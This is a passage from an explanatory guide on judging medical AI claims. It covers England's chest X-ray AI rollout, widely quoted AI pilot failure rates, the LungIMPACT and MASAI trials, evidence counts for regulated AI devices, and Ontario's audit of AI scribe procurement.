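*A third of hospital trusts not yet using AI tools* (Tanner, 2025) took its headline from the June 2025 figure and reported that 23 trusts were still not using the software 18 months after contracting was due to finish. It is also true that use had almost doubled in seven months. A forecaster needs the whole series, because a single date would make the program look like either a failure or a success.

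### Why the rollout ran late

Very little of the delay came from the AI itself. The timetable was short because hospitals were under pressure, and that pressure also left staff little time for the project, especially in winter. Selection panels received four to nine bids per network, with a lot of technical paperwork, and some members doubted they could tell the products apart. Every network then had to deal with queries from losing suppliers. Some alleged bias, and some brought legal challenges.

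The networks also had no authority to sign contracts for their member trusts. Some appointed a lead trust whose contract the others agreed to adopt. Elsewhere each trust signed its own, which added several weeks. The trusts used different systems for storing images and managing radiology work, so staff often had to repeat the technical integration at each one. Many trusts would not accept another trust's safety and privacy forms, so staff had to seek those approvals again, and some of the committees that granted them seldom met.

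Rollouts went faster where a network had already standardized its IT, where a dedicated project manager arranged the meetings, and where a senior clinician who understood AI pushed the work along. In one trust, a safety officer went through the hazard documents during a project meeting. A forecaster can ask about these conditions before a rollout begins. Better AI models would remove few of the obstacles, so a forecaster should be slow to assume that a rollout in 2027 will go much faster just because the software has improved.

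The study is a limited guide to other places because the trusts had outside funding, which many hospitals do not. The interviews may also make the process sound a little smoother than it was, because one of the two networks that stayed out of the research was having severe difficulties, but the counts of trusts cover the whole program.

### "Available", "reached" and "in use"

*AI chest X-ray tool made available to radiologists* (Hughes, 2024), published in the trade publication Digital Health on May 30, 2024, covered an announcement by the supplier Annalise.ai. The company's headline was "Transformational AI diagnostic tool made available to radiologists in over 40 NHS trusts", but the text below it read "will be made available". Six networks had chosen Annalise.ai as their preferred provider, and only a few sites in the program were live that month. Six months later, 24 trusts were live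 across all suppliers, and the total did not pass 40 until 2025.

So the announcement described a real commercial success, but its headline was about a year premature. Readers can avoid being misled by checking which stage a company's wording describes. "Selected" means that a buyer has chosen the product, "contracted" that the buyer has signed, and "live" that the software is in use with real patients. "Available" could mean almost any of these.

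Officials' claims need the same sorting. In *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026), a Civil Service World article by the consulting firm KPMG, Rob Dale of NHS England says that by July 2026 the fund had "reached" 64 trusts and was supporting one in three chest X-rays in England. The article says this beat an original target of 40 to 50 trusts. But NHS England's own page for the program, *AI Diagnostic Fund*, says the money would cover 64 trusts, so against that plan the program has met its goal rather than beaten it.

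The counts of patients are harder to reconcile. In June 2026, the Department of Health and Social Care's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026) credited the tools with a faster diagnosis or all-clear for more than 4 million patients. A month later, KPMG's article put the number of chest X-rays read with AI support at 3.2 million. The article may have used an older count, and the department may have included CT scans. But the tools can speed up a diagnosis only if they read the patient's scan, so a reader should find out how the department arrived at the 4 million before repeating it.

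NHS England's *Chest X-ray AI* (2026) is a spreadsheet of how many X-rays the software processed at each trust each month since it went live. Monthly counts like these are about the best available measure of routine use because they would show whether a trust had stopped using the software after switching it on, though they cannot show whether radiologists looked at the output.

The Nuffield Trust's follow-up study, *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (March 2026), reported that staff generally liked the tools and valued them as a second pair of eyes. Trusts varied in who used them, from radiology teams alone to a wide range of clinicians. Many trusts could not measure what difference the software made. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) had already identified this weakness at the start, when only 8 of 11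 networks submitted baseline data. One trust had to stop using its tool because the supplier went bankrupt, so a product can drop out of use even after it goes live. Widespread use also doesn't prove benefit. The LungIMPACT trial at five trusts found no significant reduction in the time from X-ray to cancer diagnosis (UCLH, 2026).

### Choosing a reference class

Suppose a company announces in January that 20 hospitals will be using its X-ray software by December. The forecaster first has to find out what stage the hospitals have reached.

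The forecast depends heavily on whether the hospitals have signed contracts, which the press release may leave out. If they have funding but no contracts, they are where the English trusts were in June 2023. The first few sites there were just starting eleven months later, so the forecast should be close to zero hospitals live by December and perhaps 7 of the 20 by the following summer. If the hospitals have already signed, most of the 20 could make the deadline, because trusts in the three networks that Ramsay and colleagues followed closely went live between two and nine months after the contract.

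The outcome needs to be defined with the same care. "All 20 hospitals" going live can be much less likely than "most of the 20 hospitals" doing so. If each hospital had a 97% chance of going live and the hospitals were independent, the chance that all 20 did would be only 0.97²⁰, or 54%. Hospitals that share a supplier and a project team are not independent, which raises both the chance that all of them go live and the chance that none does.

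The estimate also depends on whether the question is about any product or a particular company's product. A patient in England might ask whether the local hospital will use some AI for chest X-rays, while an investor in one supplier needs to know whether hospitals will choose that supplier, which is much less likely. Sixteen suppliers bid in the networks that Ramsay and colleagues studied, and the networks chose two of them, so the program could succeed completely while the other 14 got nothing from it. Each network received an average of 6.6 bids and chose one, which gave a typical bid about a 15% chance.

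Once the stage and the outcome are clear, the forecaster looks for past cases that resemble the new one in who pays, how many organizations must sign, and whether the software has to exchange data with older systems. These factors cause delay, and they often matter more than the medical task. An AI tool for chest X-rays probably has more in common with an ordinary hospital software project than with a chatbot that staff open in a web browser.

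Close matches are scarce, and small groups give very uncertain rates. If three of four similar projects succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%. For 43 of 66 trusts, it runs from about 53% to 76%, and it should be wider because trusts in the same network succeeded or failed together. A forecaster with only four close matches should also look at a broader group and choose an estimate between the two groups' rates, closer to the broader group's.

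The list of cases should also be complete, or at least not chosen by outcome. People remember the Oncology Expert Advisor because it cost so much and ended so badly. The estimate will be too low if the cases are famous failures like that one, and too high if they come from the customer stories on a vendor's website. The English program is useful because the 66 trusts were on the list before anyone knew how they would do.

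### The 95% failure rate

People who are skeptical of AI announcements often skip all this and quote a general failure rate. The best-known figure, that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots fail, comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Aditya Challapally and colleagues at NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) project that develops technology for networks of AI agents. They interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. Their main finding was that 95% of organizations were getting no return from generative AI.

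The share of organizations at each stage gives a different picture. The last column, which divides successes by pilots, is not in the report.

| Kind of tool | Investigated it | Piloted it | Implemented it successfully | Successes per pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built for a specific task | 60% | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| General-purpose chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% | 80% |

The 95% figure counts every organization that did not succeed with a task-specific tool, including the 80% that never ran a pilot and so could not have failed at one. Among organizations that ran a pilot, the failure rate was 75%. For general-purpose chatbots, the failure rate was 20%, which press coverage of the 95% figure mostly left out.

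The definition of success was also demanding. A task-specific tool counted as a success only if users or executives said it had caused a marked and lasting improvement in productivity or profit. A tool that staff used every day would be a failure if nobody had noticed a large effect, so the figure is a poor guide to routine use. It also doesn't measure profit, because it is based on what people said in interviews.

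The sample is small and not random. Five percent of 52 organizations is about three. If the 5% figure comes from those interviews, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is roughly 1% to 16%, and the way the researchers found their participants adds further uncertainty. Challapally and colleagues called the figures directionally accurate and noted that organizations might define success differently.

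The research would also have missed many slow successes, because it took place in the first half of 2025 and looked for returns six months after a pilot. England's chest-imaging program would have looked like an almost total failure six months after its planned start, but a year later two thirds of the trusts were using the software.

NANDA also had an interest in the result, because it works on AI agents that learn and remember. The report blamed the failures largely on tools that do neither, and recommended such agents instead. This is a reason to check NANDA's numbers the same way as Epic's figures for its own sepsis model, by asking who chose the cases, how they defined the outcome and what they divided by, though the conflict of interest doesn't make either set of figures wrong. Many readers who would have asked a vendor those questions accepted the 95% figure because it agreed with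 what they already believed.

The report does support a weaker claim, that in early 2025 companies had much more trouble getting value from task-specific AI than from general chatbots.

### Three more failure rates

S&P Global Market Intelligence, a business research firm, surveyed more than 1,000 people at companies in North America and Europe in 2025 and found that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI projects before production, up from 17% a year earlier. Readers often misquote this share of companies as a share of projects. For example, if 42 of 100 companies abandon 60% of their projects, the other 58 abandon 20%, and all have the same number of projects, then about 37% of all projects are abandoned. Other assumptions would give a higher or lower rate.

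A more useful figure from the same survey is that the average organization scrapped 46% of its AI proofs of concept (small trials to see whether an idea works) before production. That can serve as a rough base rate for companies in general. It covers all industries and relies on respondents' memories. It also counts a cheap trial that a company sensibly stopped after a month the same as a disappointing $62 million project.

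People attribute an 88% failure rate for AI pilots to the consulting firm Capgemini, usually without giving the survey question or the sample. Without those details, the Capgemini version is no basis for a forecast. The same number has a clearer source in 2025 research by the market analysts IDC with the computer maker Lenovo, which found that only 4 of every 33 proofs of concept reached wide deployment. This research counts projects, which is what a forecaster wants, but wide deployment is harder to reach than use in one department, and Lenovo sells equipment and services to companies that want to get past the pilot stage.

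The 80% figure attributed to RAND, a US research organization, comes from other people's work that a RAND report cited. In that report, *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects and How They Can Succeed* (2024), James Ryseff and colleagues wrote that "by some estimates" more than 80% of AI projects fail. Their own research consisted of interviews with 65 experienced data scientists and engineers about why projects go wrong. The interviews help identify causes, such as leaders who misunderstand the problem or data too poor to train a model. They cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because the team asked about failures and did not count how many projects succeeded.

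### Usable rates by stage

Nobody keeps a list of all the demonstrations that vendors give, so nobody can work out what share of them lead to deployment. A few rates exist for particular stages between demonstration and deployment, most of them from a single program or survey.

| Starting point | Outcome | Rate or time | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier bids to one hospital network | Network chooses it | about 15% | Ramsay and colleagues | One national program with a few strong suppliers |
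| Hospital has funding, no contract | In use after 17 months | 36% | Ramsay and colleagues | Outside funding, 66 trusts in 12 networks |
| Hospital has funding, no contract | In use after 24 months | 65% | Ramsay and colleagues | The same |
| Hospital has funding, no contract | "Reached" after 37 months | up to 97% | Civil Service World | An official's count, which may include trusts that have since stopped |
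| Hospital network has signed a contract | In use | 2 to 9 months | Ramsay and colleagues | Only three networks |
| Company in any industry runs a proof of concept | Production | 54% | S&P Global | Respondents' estimates |
| Company in any industry runs a proof of concept | Wide deployment | 12% | IDC and Lenovo | Stricter outcome, interested sponsor |
| Company pilots a task-specific generative AI tool | Marked and lasting improvement | 25% | NANDA | Very small sample, short follow-up |

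The two rows on proofs of concept differ by more than a factor of four, although people quote both as the success rate of AI pilots. A forecaster with no better data can use 12% to 54% as a plausible range. For a funded hospital purchase, the English figures are a much closer match, and they suggest that the software usually does come into use, but later than expected.

None of the rows fits the Oncology Expert Advisor in October 2013, when it had a demonstration, a research contract and no outside hospital committed to using it. For a project like that, the forecaster has to start with a low and very uncertain estimate, and raise it if a second hospital signs a contract or the software starts reading live patient records.

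## Ask whether using the product has helped patients

A hospital can use an accurate product every day without making anyone healthier. For a patient to benefit, the correct output has to reach a doctor in time and change what the doctor decides. The hospital then has to carry out that decision, and the different or earlier treatment has to improve the patient's health.

### How a gain can disappear

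Suppose 100 patients develop sepsis and a tool flags 80 of them. Doctors are already treating 60 of the 80. They act on the alert for 10 of the other 20 and dismiss the other 10 alerts as false. If earlier antibiotics save one in ten of the patients who get them, the tool saves one life. In this invented example, the vendor could truthfully advertise that its tool detects 80% of sepsis cases. Saving one life per 100 cases may well justify the price, but a buyer can't work out how many lives the tool saves from its detection rate alone.

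Researchers distinguish process measures, which describe the work, such as reporting time, from patient outcomes, such as survival or disability. Process measures are popular because they are quick and cheap to collect. Every scan has a reporting time, whereas few patients die during a study. But a faster step helps only if the next step can start sooner. If a clinic meets on Thursdays, a patient whose result arrives on Monday instead of Tuesday is still seen on Thursday.

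A gain can also disappear before anyone makes a decision. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own. The physicians may have written poor prompts, or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test why the model helped so little. The trial was small and the model is now old, but a more accurate model would not necessarily have helped these physicians, since those with GPT-4 already had access to better answers than their own.

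### LungIMPACT: faster reports, no faster diagnosis

Chest X-ray software, which two thirds of the trusts in England's program were using by June 2025, has had an unusually direct test. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports the LungIMPACT trial, which ran at five NHS trusts from July 2023 to December 2024. Qure.ai's qXR software checked X-rays requested by family doctors and marked anything that looked abnormal. On randomly chosen days it also alerted the radiology department, so that staff could report the abnormal X-rays first. The researchers compared 45,987 X-rays from those days with 47,339 from days without alerts.

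| Median time from the X-ray to | Days without alerts | Days with alerts |
|---|---|---|
| The report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| An urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| A CT scan that the X-ray report had called for | 7 days | 6 days |
| A lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| The start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the reporting time changed more than chance would explain. The cancers in the two groups were also at similar stages at diagnosis.

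A vendor could truthfully advertise 27% faster reporting based on the first row. The researchers compared geometric means, which take every wait into account but limit the effect of a few very long ones, and found that reporting was 15% faster. Either way, the typical saving was 13 hours in a wait of 46 days, and patients would have had their diagnosis that much sooner only if every hour had carried through to it.

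The long waits came after the report. "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next," said Nick Woznitza, the trial's principal investigator, in a statement from UCLH, the London hospital trust that led the research. The next steps he listed were telling the patient, the CT appointment, the clinic slot and the specialists' meeting about the case. National figures for April 2025 fit this account. The median wait was 15 days for a chest CT and two days for the report on an X-ray requested by a family doctor, which is the wait the software shortened.

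England's national standard is a CT within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, preferably on the same day. According to the trial's entry in the ISRCTN registry, patients might wait at the hospital on alert days while staff checked the result, then go straight to a scan. That hardly ever happened. Hospitals did 88 same-day scans on days with alerts and 84 on days without them.

An earlier trial without AI did make diagnosis faster. *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022) tested a service in which a radiographer reported the X-ray immediately and could send the patient for a CT the same day. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. Only 49 patients had cancer, so the true effect could be quite a bit larger or smaller, but the result suggests that a fast report helps when the hospital can act on it at once.

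### What LungIMPACT leaves open

The software marked the X-rays on every day of the trial, and staff could see the marks when they wrote their reports. Only the alerts differed, so the trial did not compare using AI with not using it. LungIMPACT is therefore good evidence against paying extra for software that reorders the queue in hospitals like these, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the software helps radiologists find cancers.

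Some of the trial's other data suggest that it might. In 53 patients who turned out to have lung cancer, the software had flagged the X-ray as abnormal but a human had reported it as normal. These patients waited a median of 106 days for their diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both had found an abnormality. Acting on the flags might have led to earlier diagnoses for some of them. However, "abnormal" covered any finding, so the flag may not always have concerned the tumor.

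Acting on every flag would also create a lot of work. The software and the report disagreed about 28,261 X-rays, or 30% of the total. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these and found nothing that needed action in 21,511, or 81%. (The paper's abstract gives a higher number of actionable X-rays, 6,750, which appears to include 1,756 that nobody reviewed.)

Woznitza and colleagues write that the trial showed "conclusively" that prioritization had no impact on time to CT or to diagnosis. That claim is a little too strong for diagnosis. Only 558 patients had cancer, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 17% faster to 16% slower, or roughly a week either way. The interval for time to CT is much narrower, from 7% faster to 2% slower, although many of those scans were unrelated to the X-ray.

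Before the LungIMPACT results came out, weaker evidence had suggested the opposite. Carey's trade story, *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing*, appeared while the trial was still adding patients. At one English trust, the time from X-ray to CT fell from 6 days to 3.6 after it introduced AI, and a Scottish service cut the average time to treatment from 58 days to 51. Both had reorganized other parts of the service at the same time, and the Scottish one had added a radiologist, administrative support and someone to guide patients through the system. Woznitza and colleagues point out that nobody can tell how much of either improvement came from the AI. A vendor could still easily use figures like these in its customer stories.

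A much smaller saving than 13 hours can matter when the illness moves faster. At four stroke centers, software that spotted blocked brain arteries on CT scans and messaged the whole team cut the time to clot removal by about 11 minutes, according to Sánchez. The trial had 243 treated patients, too few to tell whether they recovered better. But other research has established that faster clot removal leaves people less disabled, so the software probably helped patients. We can't infer the same from the faster reports in LungIMPACT, because they did not lead to earlier diagnosis.

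### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence for any medical AI product probably comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in The Lancet, reports its final results. The trial enrolled 105,934 women in 2021 and 2022. For half of them, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, which is the standard method. For the other half, software called Transpara rated the risk of each examination and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the low- and intermediate-risk examinations, and two read the high-risk ones. Swedish public bodies and a cancer charity funded the trial.

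The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, breast cancers that doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. They matter because screening missed them or they grew quickly, and they tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening.

| Claim | With AI | Without AI | Does the trial support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening finds more cancers | 6.4 per 1,000 women | 5.0 per 1,000 | Yes |
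| Screening finds a larger share of all cancers | 80.5% | 73.8% | Yes |
| False alarms are no more common | 98.5% specificity | 98.5% specificity | Yes |
| Radiologists have less reading to do | 44% less | | Yes, compared with two readers per mammogram |
| Interval cancers are not much more common | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 | Yes |
| Interval cancers are less common | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 | Not shown |
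| Fewer women die of breast cancer | not measured | not measured | No |

The researchers wanted to be sure that using fewer radiologists would not let many more cancers through, so they designed the trial to rule out an increase of 20% or more in interval cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial succeeded because the top of that range is below 1.20. But the range also includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the trial leaves open whether AI lowers the rate of interval cancers.

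The 12% reduction is the difference between 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. If the AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 40% of the time. A trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 12% reduction. The best single estimate is still 12%, not zero, but the true effect could be a much larger reduction or a modest increase.

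ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, chose the weakest of these results for its headline. Its *MASAI RCT* (2026) announced a "12% reduction in interval cancer rate" and did not mention that the difference was not statistically significant. Further down, it did call the reduction "noninferior", a term few readers outside medicine would understand. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona with no declared conflict of interest, also accepted the figure, calling it a clinically relevant improvement in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). He did caution that the trial covered one country, one AI system and fairly experienced radiologists.

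### More cancers found, but which ones?

The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% is statistically significant but easy to misread. The percentage is the share of cancers that were found at screening rather than afterward, as interval cancers. Screening found 338 of 420 cancers with AI and 262 of 355 without it. So the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers.

The two groups were almost the same size and were randomly assigned, so they should have started with about the same number of cancers. The next screening round would probably have found some of the AI group's 65 extra cancers anyway, and finding them early may help those women. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused symptoms, and treating those does only harm. Some of the difference may be luck. The percentage goes up whichever explanation is right. If the AI group had had 93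 interval cancers like the other group, its percentage would still have been 78.4%.

An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre raised the possibility of overdiagnosis when the interim results came out in 2023, and the final results do not settle the question. Encouragingly, the AI group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), large (38 against 48) or of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues reported these counts descriptively, so they justify further study but are not proof. Kristina Lång, the senior researcher, told Live Science that the interval cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality". If so, a trial that showed a clear fall in interval cancers would be strong evidence of fewer deaths, but MASAI was too small to show such a fall.

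Doctors use colonoscopy to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. In a trial with 685 patients that Sánchez describes, software that highlights possible growths raised the share of patients found to have at least one adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Most of the extra adenomas were less than a centimeter across. Removing them may prevent some cancers, but neither this trial nor a second one with 1,058 patients measured how many people later developed cancer.

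Even so, MASAI's result is strong enough that a health service short of radiologists could reasonably buy the software just for the 44% cut in reading, since the trial ruled out a large increase in missed cancers. The cut was 44.3% in the interim analysis of the first 80,033 women and 44.2% in the full trial. It would not carry over to the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram and there is no second reading to drop.

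### How often anyone tests for benefit

Most products have not been tested in a trial like MASAI or LungIMPACT. Abulibdeh, Lunde and colleagues found patient outcome studies for three of 1,357 FDA-authorized AI devices and could link only 34 to a registered trial of any kind. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials. The main measure was accuracy or another indirect sign of benefit in 28 trials, a process measure in three and a patient outcome in three. Only three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial.

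An earlier paper, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025), found a similar number for outcomes using a different method. It reviewed the FDA's summaries of its decisions on 691 devices. Six summaries mentioned a randomized trial, five reported a measure of efficiency such as time to treatment, and three reported patient outcomes.

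In Europe, Antonissen and colleagues repeated a 2020 count of radiology products with a CE mark. The 2023 column includes only papers added since the first count.

| | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Products on the market | 100 | 173 |
| Products with at least one peer-reviewed paper | 36% | 66% |
| Products with evidence of more than accuracy | 18% | 31% |
| Papers independent of the vendor | 116 of 237 (49%) | 188 of 421 (45%) |
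| Papers that followed patients forward in time | 45 of 237 (19%) | 66 of 421 (16%) |

The amount of evidence grew much faster than its quality. At most 31% of products have evidence about patients' health, since the 31% includes studies of treatment decisions and costs. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* lists no studies of patient outcomes for lung nodule software, and only four of the 60 studies tested the product prospectively.

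### What the counts miss

The American counts differ widely on everything except patient outcomes. Abulibdeh and colleagues found peer-reviewed publications for 12 devices, or 0.9%, while Lin and colleagues found them for 272, or 39%, on a shorter and older list. The results differ mainly because the teams searched differently. Abulibdeh's team looked for papers linked to registered trials, and Lin's team searched two medical research databases for each device and its maker. So a headline saying that fewer than 1% of AI devices have published research would be badly wrong.

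Trials are also more common than one would guess from the figure of 34. A 2024 count covered by MedTech Dive found 148 devices that had been tested prospectively, 22 of them in randomized trials. According to Hayes (2025), in *Study*, another team found clinical performance studies for 505 of 903 devices at the time of clearance. Such studies can be small, though, and need not compare the device with ordinary care.

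Abulibdeh and colleagues seem to have missed MASAI, although the trial is in ClinicalTrials.gov and *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* says the FDA has authorized Transpara. The team took trial numbers from links on the FDA's pages about each device, which may not mention trials run by researchers in other countries. None of the 34 trials is listed as taking place only in a single country outside the United States. LungIMPACT is in a different registry, so a search of ClinicalTrials.gov would not find it. Adding both trials would change the impression that hardly anyone runs large trials of these products, but it might not change the count of three, because LungIMPACT measured waiting times and MASAI measured interval cancers, which are arguably a measure of the screening test.

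Antonissen and colleagues stopped searching for studies in March 2023, and they name MASAI as an example of a later one. Companies also keep some of their own studies private.

### Why a missing trial is not a failed one

Outcome trials are so rare that a buyer can learn almost nothing about a product from not finding one. Suppose 2% of helpful products have an outcome trial, compared with 0.2% of unhelpful ones. Then 98% of the helpful products and 99.8% of the unhelpful ones have no trial, so finding none should barely change a buyer's estimate of whether a product helps patients. The buyer should rely on other evidence, including how accurate the product is and whether doctors can act on its output.

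Many products lack evidence because they are new. Among the 85 radiology products that were on the European market in both 2020 and 2023, the share with a published paper rose from 39% to 81%. A paper can be unfavorable, and most of these papers concerned accuracy. But a reader who treated the lack of a paper in 2020 as a bad sign would have penalized many companies for having new products.

Companies also have little financial reason to pay for an outcome trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues note that insurers may cover a cleared device without evidence of better outcomes, and that the software may be out of date by the time a trial ends. MASAI has that problem. The women in it had their mammograms in 2021 and 2022, and a hospital buying Transpara now would probably get a newer version.

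A lack of published results is more informative when the company has run a trial. Only 12 of the 34 devices with registered trials had results in the registry. Some of the other trials were probably still running, which a buyer can check by looking up the planned completion date. If a trial ended three years ago and the company has still not posted results, the buyer has a good reason to call and ask about them.

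For some products, evidence of accuracy is enough. Van Leeuwen and colleagues, who made the 2020 count, argue that if software takes a measurement that radiologists otherwise take by hand, an outcome trial may only drive up the price. Doctors already know how to use the measurement, so the buyer only needs to know that it is right. The argument is much weaker for software that produces a new kind of warning, because nobody yet knows how doctors will respond to it.

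### Questions that separate accuracy, process and outcome

Suppose a vendor claims in a brochure that its product "finds more disease, speeds up care and improves outcomes". Those are three separate claims, and the vendor may have evidence for only one. A buyer can ask a few questions to find out which claims have evidence behind them.

- What did the study count? Correct diagnoses are evidence of accuracy, and hours, alerts and readings are evidence about the process. Only deaths, complications, disability, symptoms and the like are evidence about patients' health. If the brochure uses the word "outcomes", the buyer should ask for the list.
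- What did the comparison group get? In LungIMPACT both groups had AI, so the trial cannot show what AI adds. In a before-and-after study, the buyer should ask what else the hospital changed.
- How often did the output change what a doctor did? The vendor may know how many alerts were correct without knowing how many were news to anyone.
- What does the patient wait for next, and for how long? The hospital can answer this from its own records. If patients wait 15 days for a CT, extra scanning slots may help them more than a report that arrives 13 hours sooner.
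- What connects the measured result to patients' health? For minutes saved in stroke care there is good research. For small growths found in a colonoscopy the connection is plausible, but nobody has measured its size for AI.
- How many patients had the outcome, and how large an effect could the study have missed? With 175 interval cancers among almost 106,000 women, MASAI could not reliably detect a 12% change. A vendor's study of 500 patients with four deaths could not detect even a halving of the death rate, so it is no evidence that the product saves lives and no evidence that it doesn't.

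## Weigh audits, clinicians' reports and independent tests

Auditors examine how governments buy medical AI, doctors describe what it is like to use, and researchers test it and publish the failures. None of them is selling the product, so readers often accept their figures without asking the questions they would ask a company. AI scribes, which draft doctors' notes, are a good example for practicing those questions because an audit, many surveys and at least two randomized trials cover them.

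### What Ontario's auditors found

In April 2025, Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, made a list of 20 approved AI scribe vendors available to doctors, who could still buy from others. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), published on May 12, describes how the agency chose them. Every bidder received the same two recordings of simulated visits and sent back the notes its scribe had produced. Medical professionals from two health organizations, OntarioMD and Ontario Health, then graded the notes. The auditors read the graders' comments, without testing any scribes themselves, and found errors for all 20 approved vendors.

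| Error | Vendors, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Invented content | 9 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Missed key mental-health details in at least one visit | 17 |
| Missed them in both visits | 6 |

The invented content included blood tests and therapy referrals that nobody in the recordings had mentioned. It also included a statement that "no masses" had been found, although nobody had discussed masses. A doctor who reads that statement a year later could believe that an examination had ruled out a lump.

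These figures count vendors and are easy to misread as error rates. Twelve of the 20 vendors recorded a wrong drug, but that does not mean 60% of notes contain one. The audit gives enough information to work out a rate for the missed mental-health details. Eleven vendors missed them in one of their two notes and six missed them in both, so 23 of the 40 notes, or 58%, left out something important.

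The vendors produced the notes offline and signed a statement that they had not edited them. Testing offline normally makes a product look better than it is, but here it makes the errors look worse, because a company that had every opportunity to check two short notes still sent one with the wrong drug in it.

### How a scribe could pass with no points for accuracy

Supply Ontario scored the bids out of 530 points and approved those that reached 371.

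| Criterion | Maximum | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, apart from bias | 120 | 83 |
| System security | 93 | 55 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as templates and languages | 47 | 43 |
| Interface, training and price | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 6 |
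| Total | 530 | 405 |

No criterion had a minimum score. A bidder that scored zero for accuracy (20 points), security (93) and bias controls (10) would lose 123 points and could still pass with 407.

That bidder would need full marks for everything else, which is unlikely. The average approved vendor earned 332 points outside those three criteria and would have failed without them. A zero for accuracy alone is a more realistic worry, because the average approved vendor would still have scored 393 and passed easily. A company with no presence in Ontario, however, would have needed a perfect score on everything else to reach 371.

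Supply Ontario defended the weights by pointing out that bidders also had to meet mandatory requirements before the scoring began. But at that stage the vendors simply confirmed that they complied. Eleven of the 20 never submitted an outside security report or certificate, and five did not submit assessments of security threats and privacy risks, though all of them declared that they had the documents.

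Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two family doctors who use AI scribes, consider this reliance on the vendors' word the most important finding, well ahead of the hallucinations that made the news. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, they point out that doctors had been assured that approved scribes met provincial requirements. Their reading is probably right for a buyer, because an error in a note belongs to one version of one product, while a doctor who trusts the approved list is relying on the method used to compile it.

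### The recommendations and the replies

Auditor General Shelley Spence recommended that Supply Ontario give more weight to accuracy, security, privacy and bias in future AI purchases, and set a minimum score for each. She also called for outside security reports every year, evidence of bias testing, live demonstrations, and a feature that makes doctors confirm they have reviewed each note. Supply Ontario refused to change the weights but agreed to the minimum scores. It accepted the other recommendations, but promised only to "consider" live demonstrations and to find out whether the confirmation feature was feasible.

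Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that the hallucinations occurred while officials were evaluating the scribes, not in appointments, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. That is true, but a test before purchase is meant to predict what will happen in appointments. Crawford also said that practitioners will always review the notes, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). OntarioMD's guidelines tell doctors to do so, but the software didn't require it. Even a careful doctor will probably find it harder to notice a missing remark about a patient's mood than a wrong drug.

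Will Falk, a consultant who has written about AI in Canadian health care, objected that the test covered old software. "The Auditor General's report headline that 2024-era scribes hallucinated is not news," he said in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026). Falk is right about the software's age. The approved list opened in April 2025, so the test results were more than a year old when Spence published them, and 12 out of 20 is not a reliable estimate for scribes on sale at the end of 2026. The criticism of the scoring still largely applies, because a better language model does not change the weight that a purchasing agency gives to accuracy. A vendor that has fixed the errors can also show this easily by running the same two recordings through its current version.

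The test has other limits that matter whatever the version. It used only two recordings, so a scribe that handled both without error could still make errors in as many as 78% of visits, by the exact form of the calculation behind the rule of three. Every vendor received the same two, so a single drug name that was hard to hear might explain all 12 wrong drugs. The graders also had no doctors' notes on the same recordings for comparison. Doctors forget and mishear things too, and the audit doesn't show whether the scribes do so more often.

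### What clinicians' reports can show

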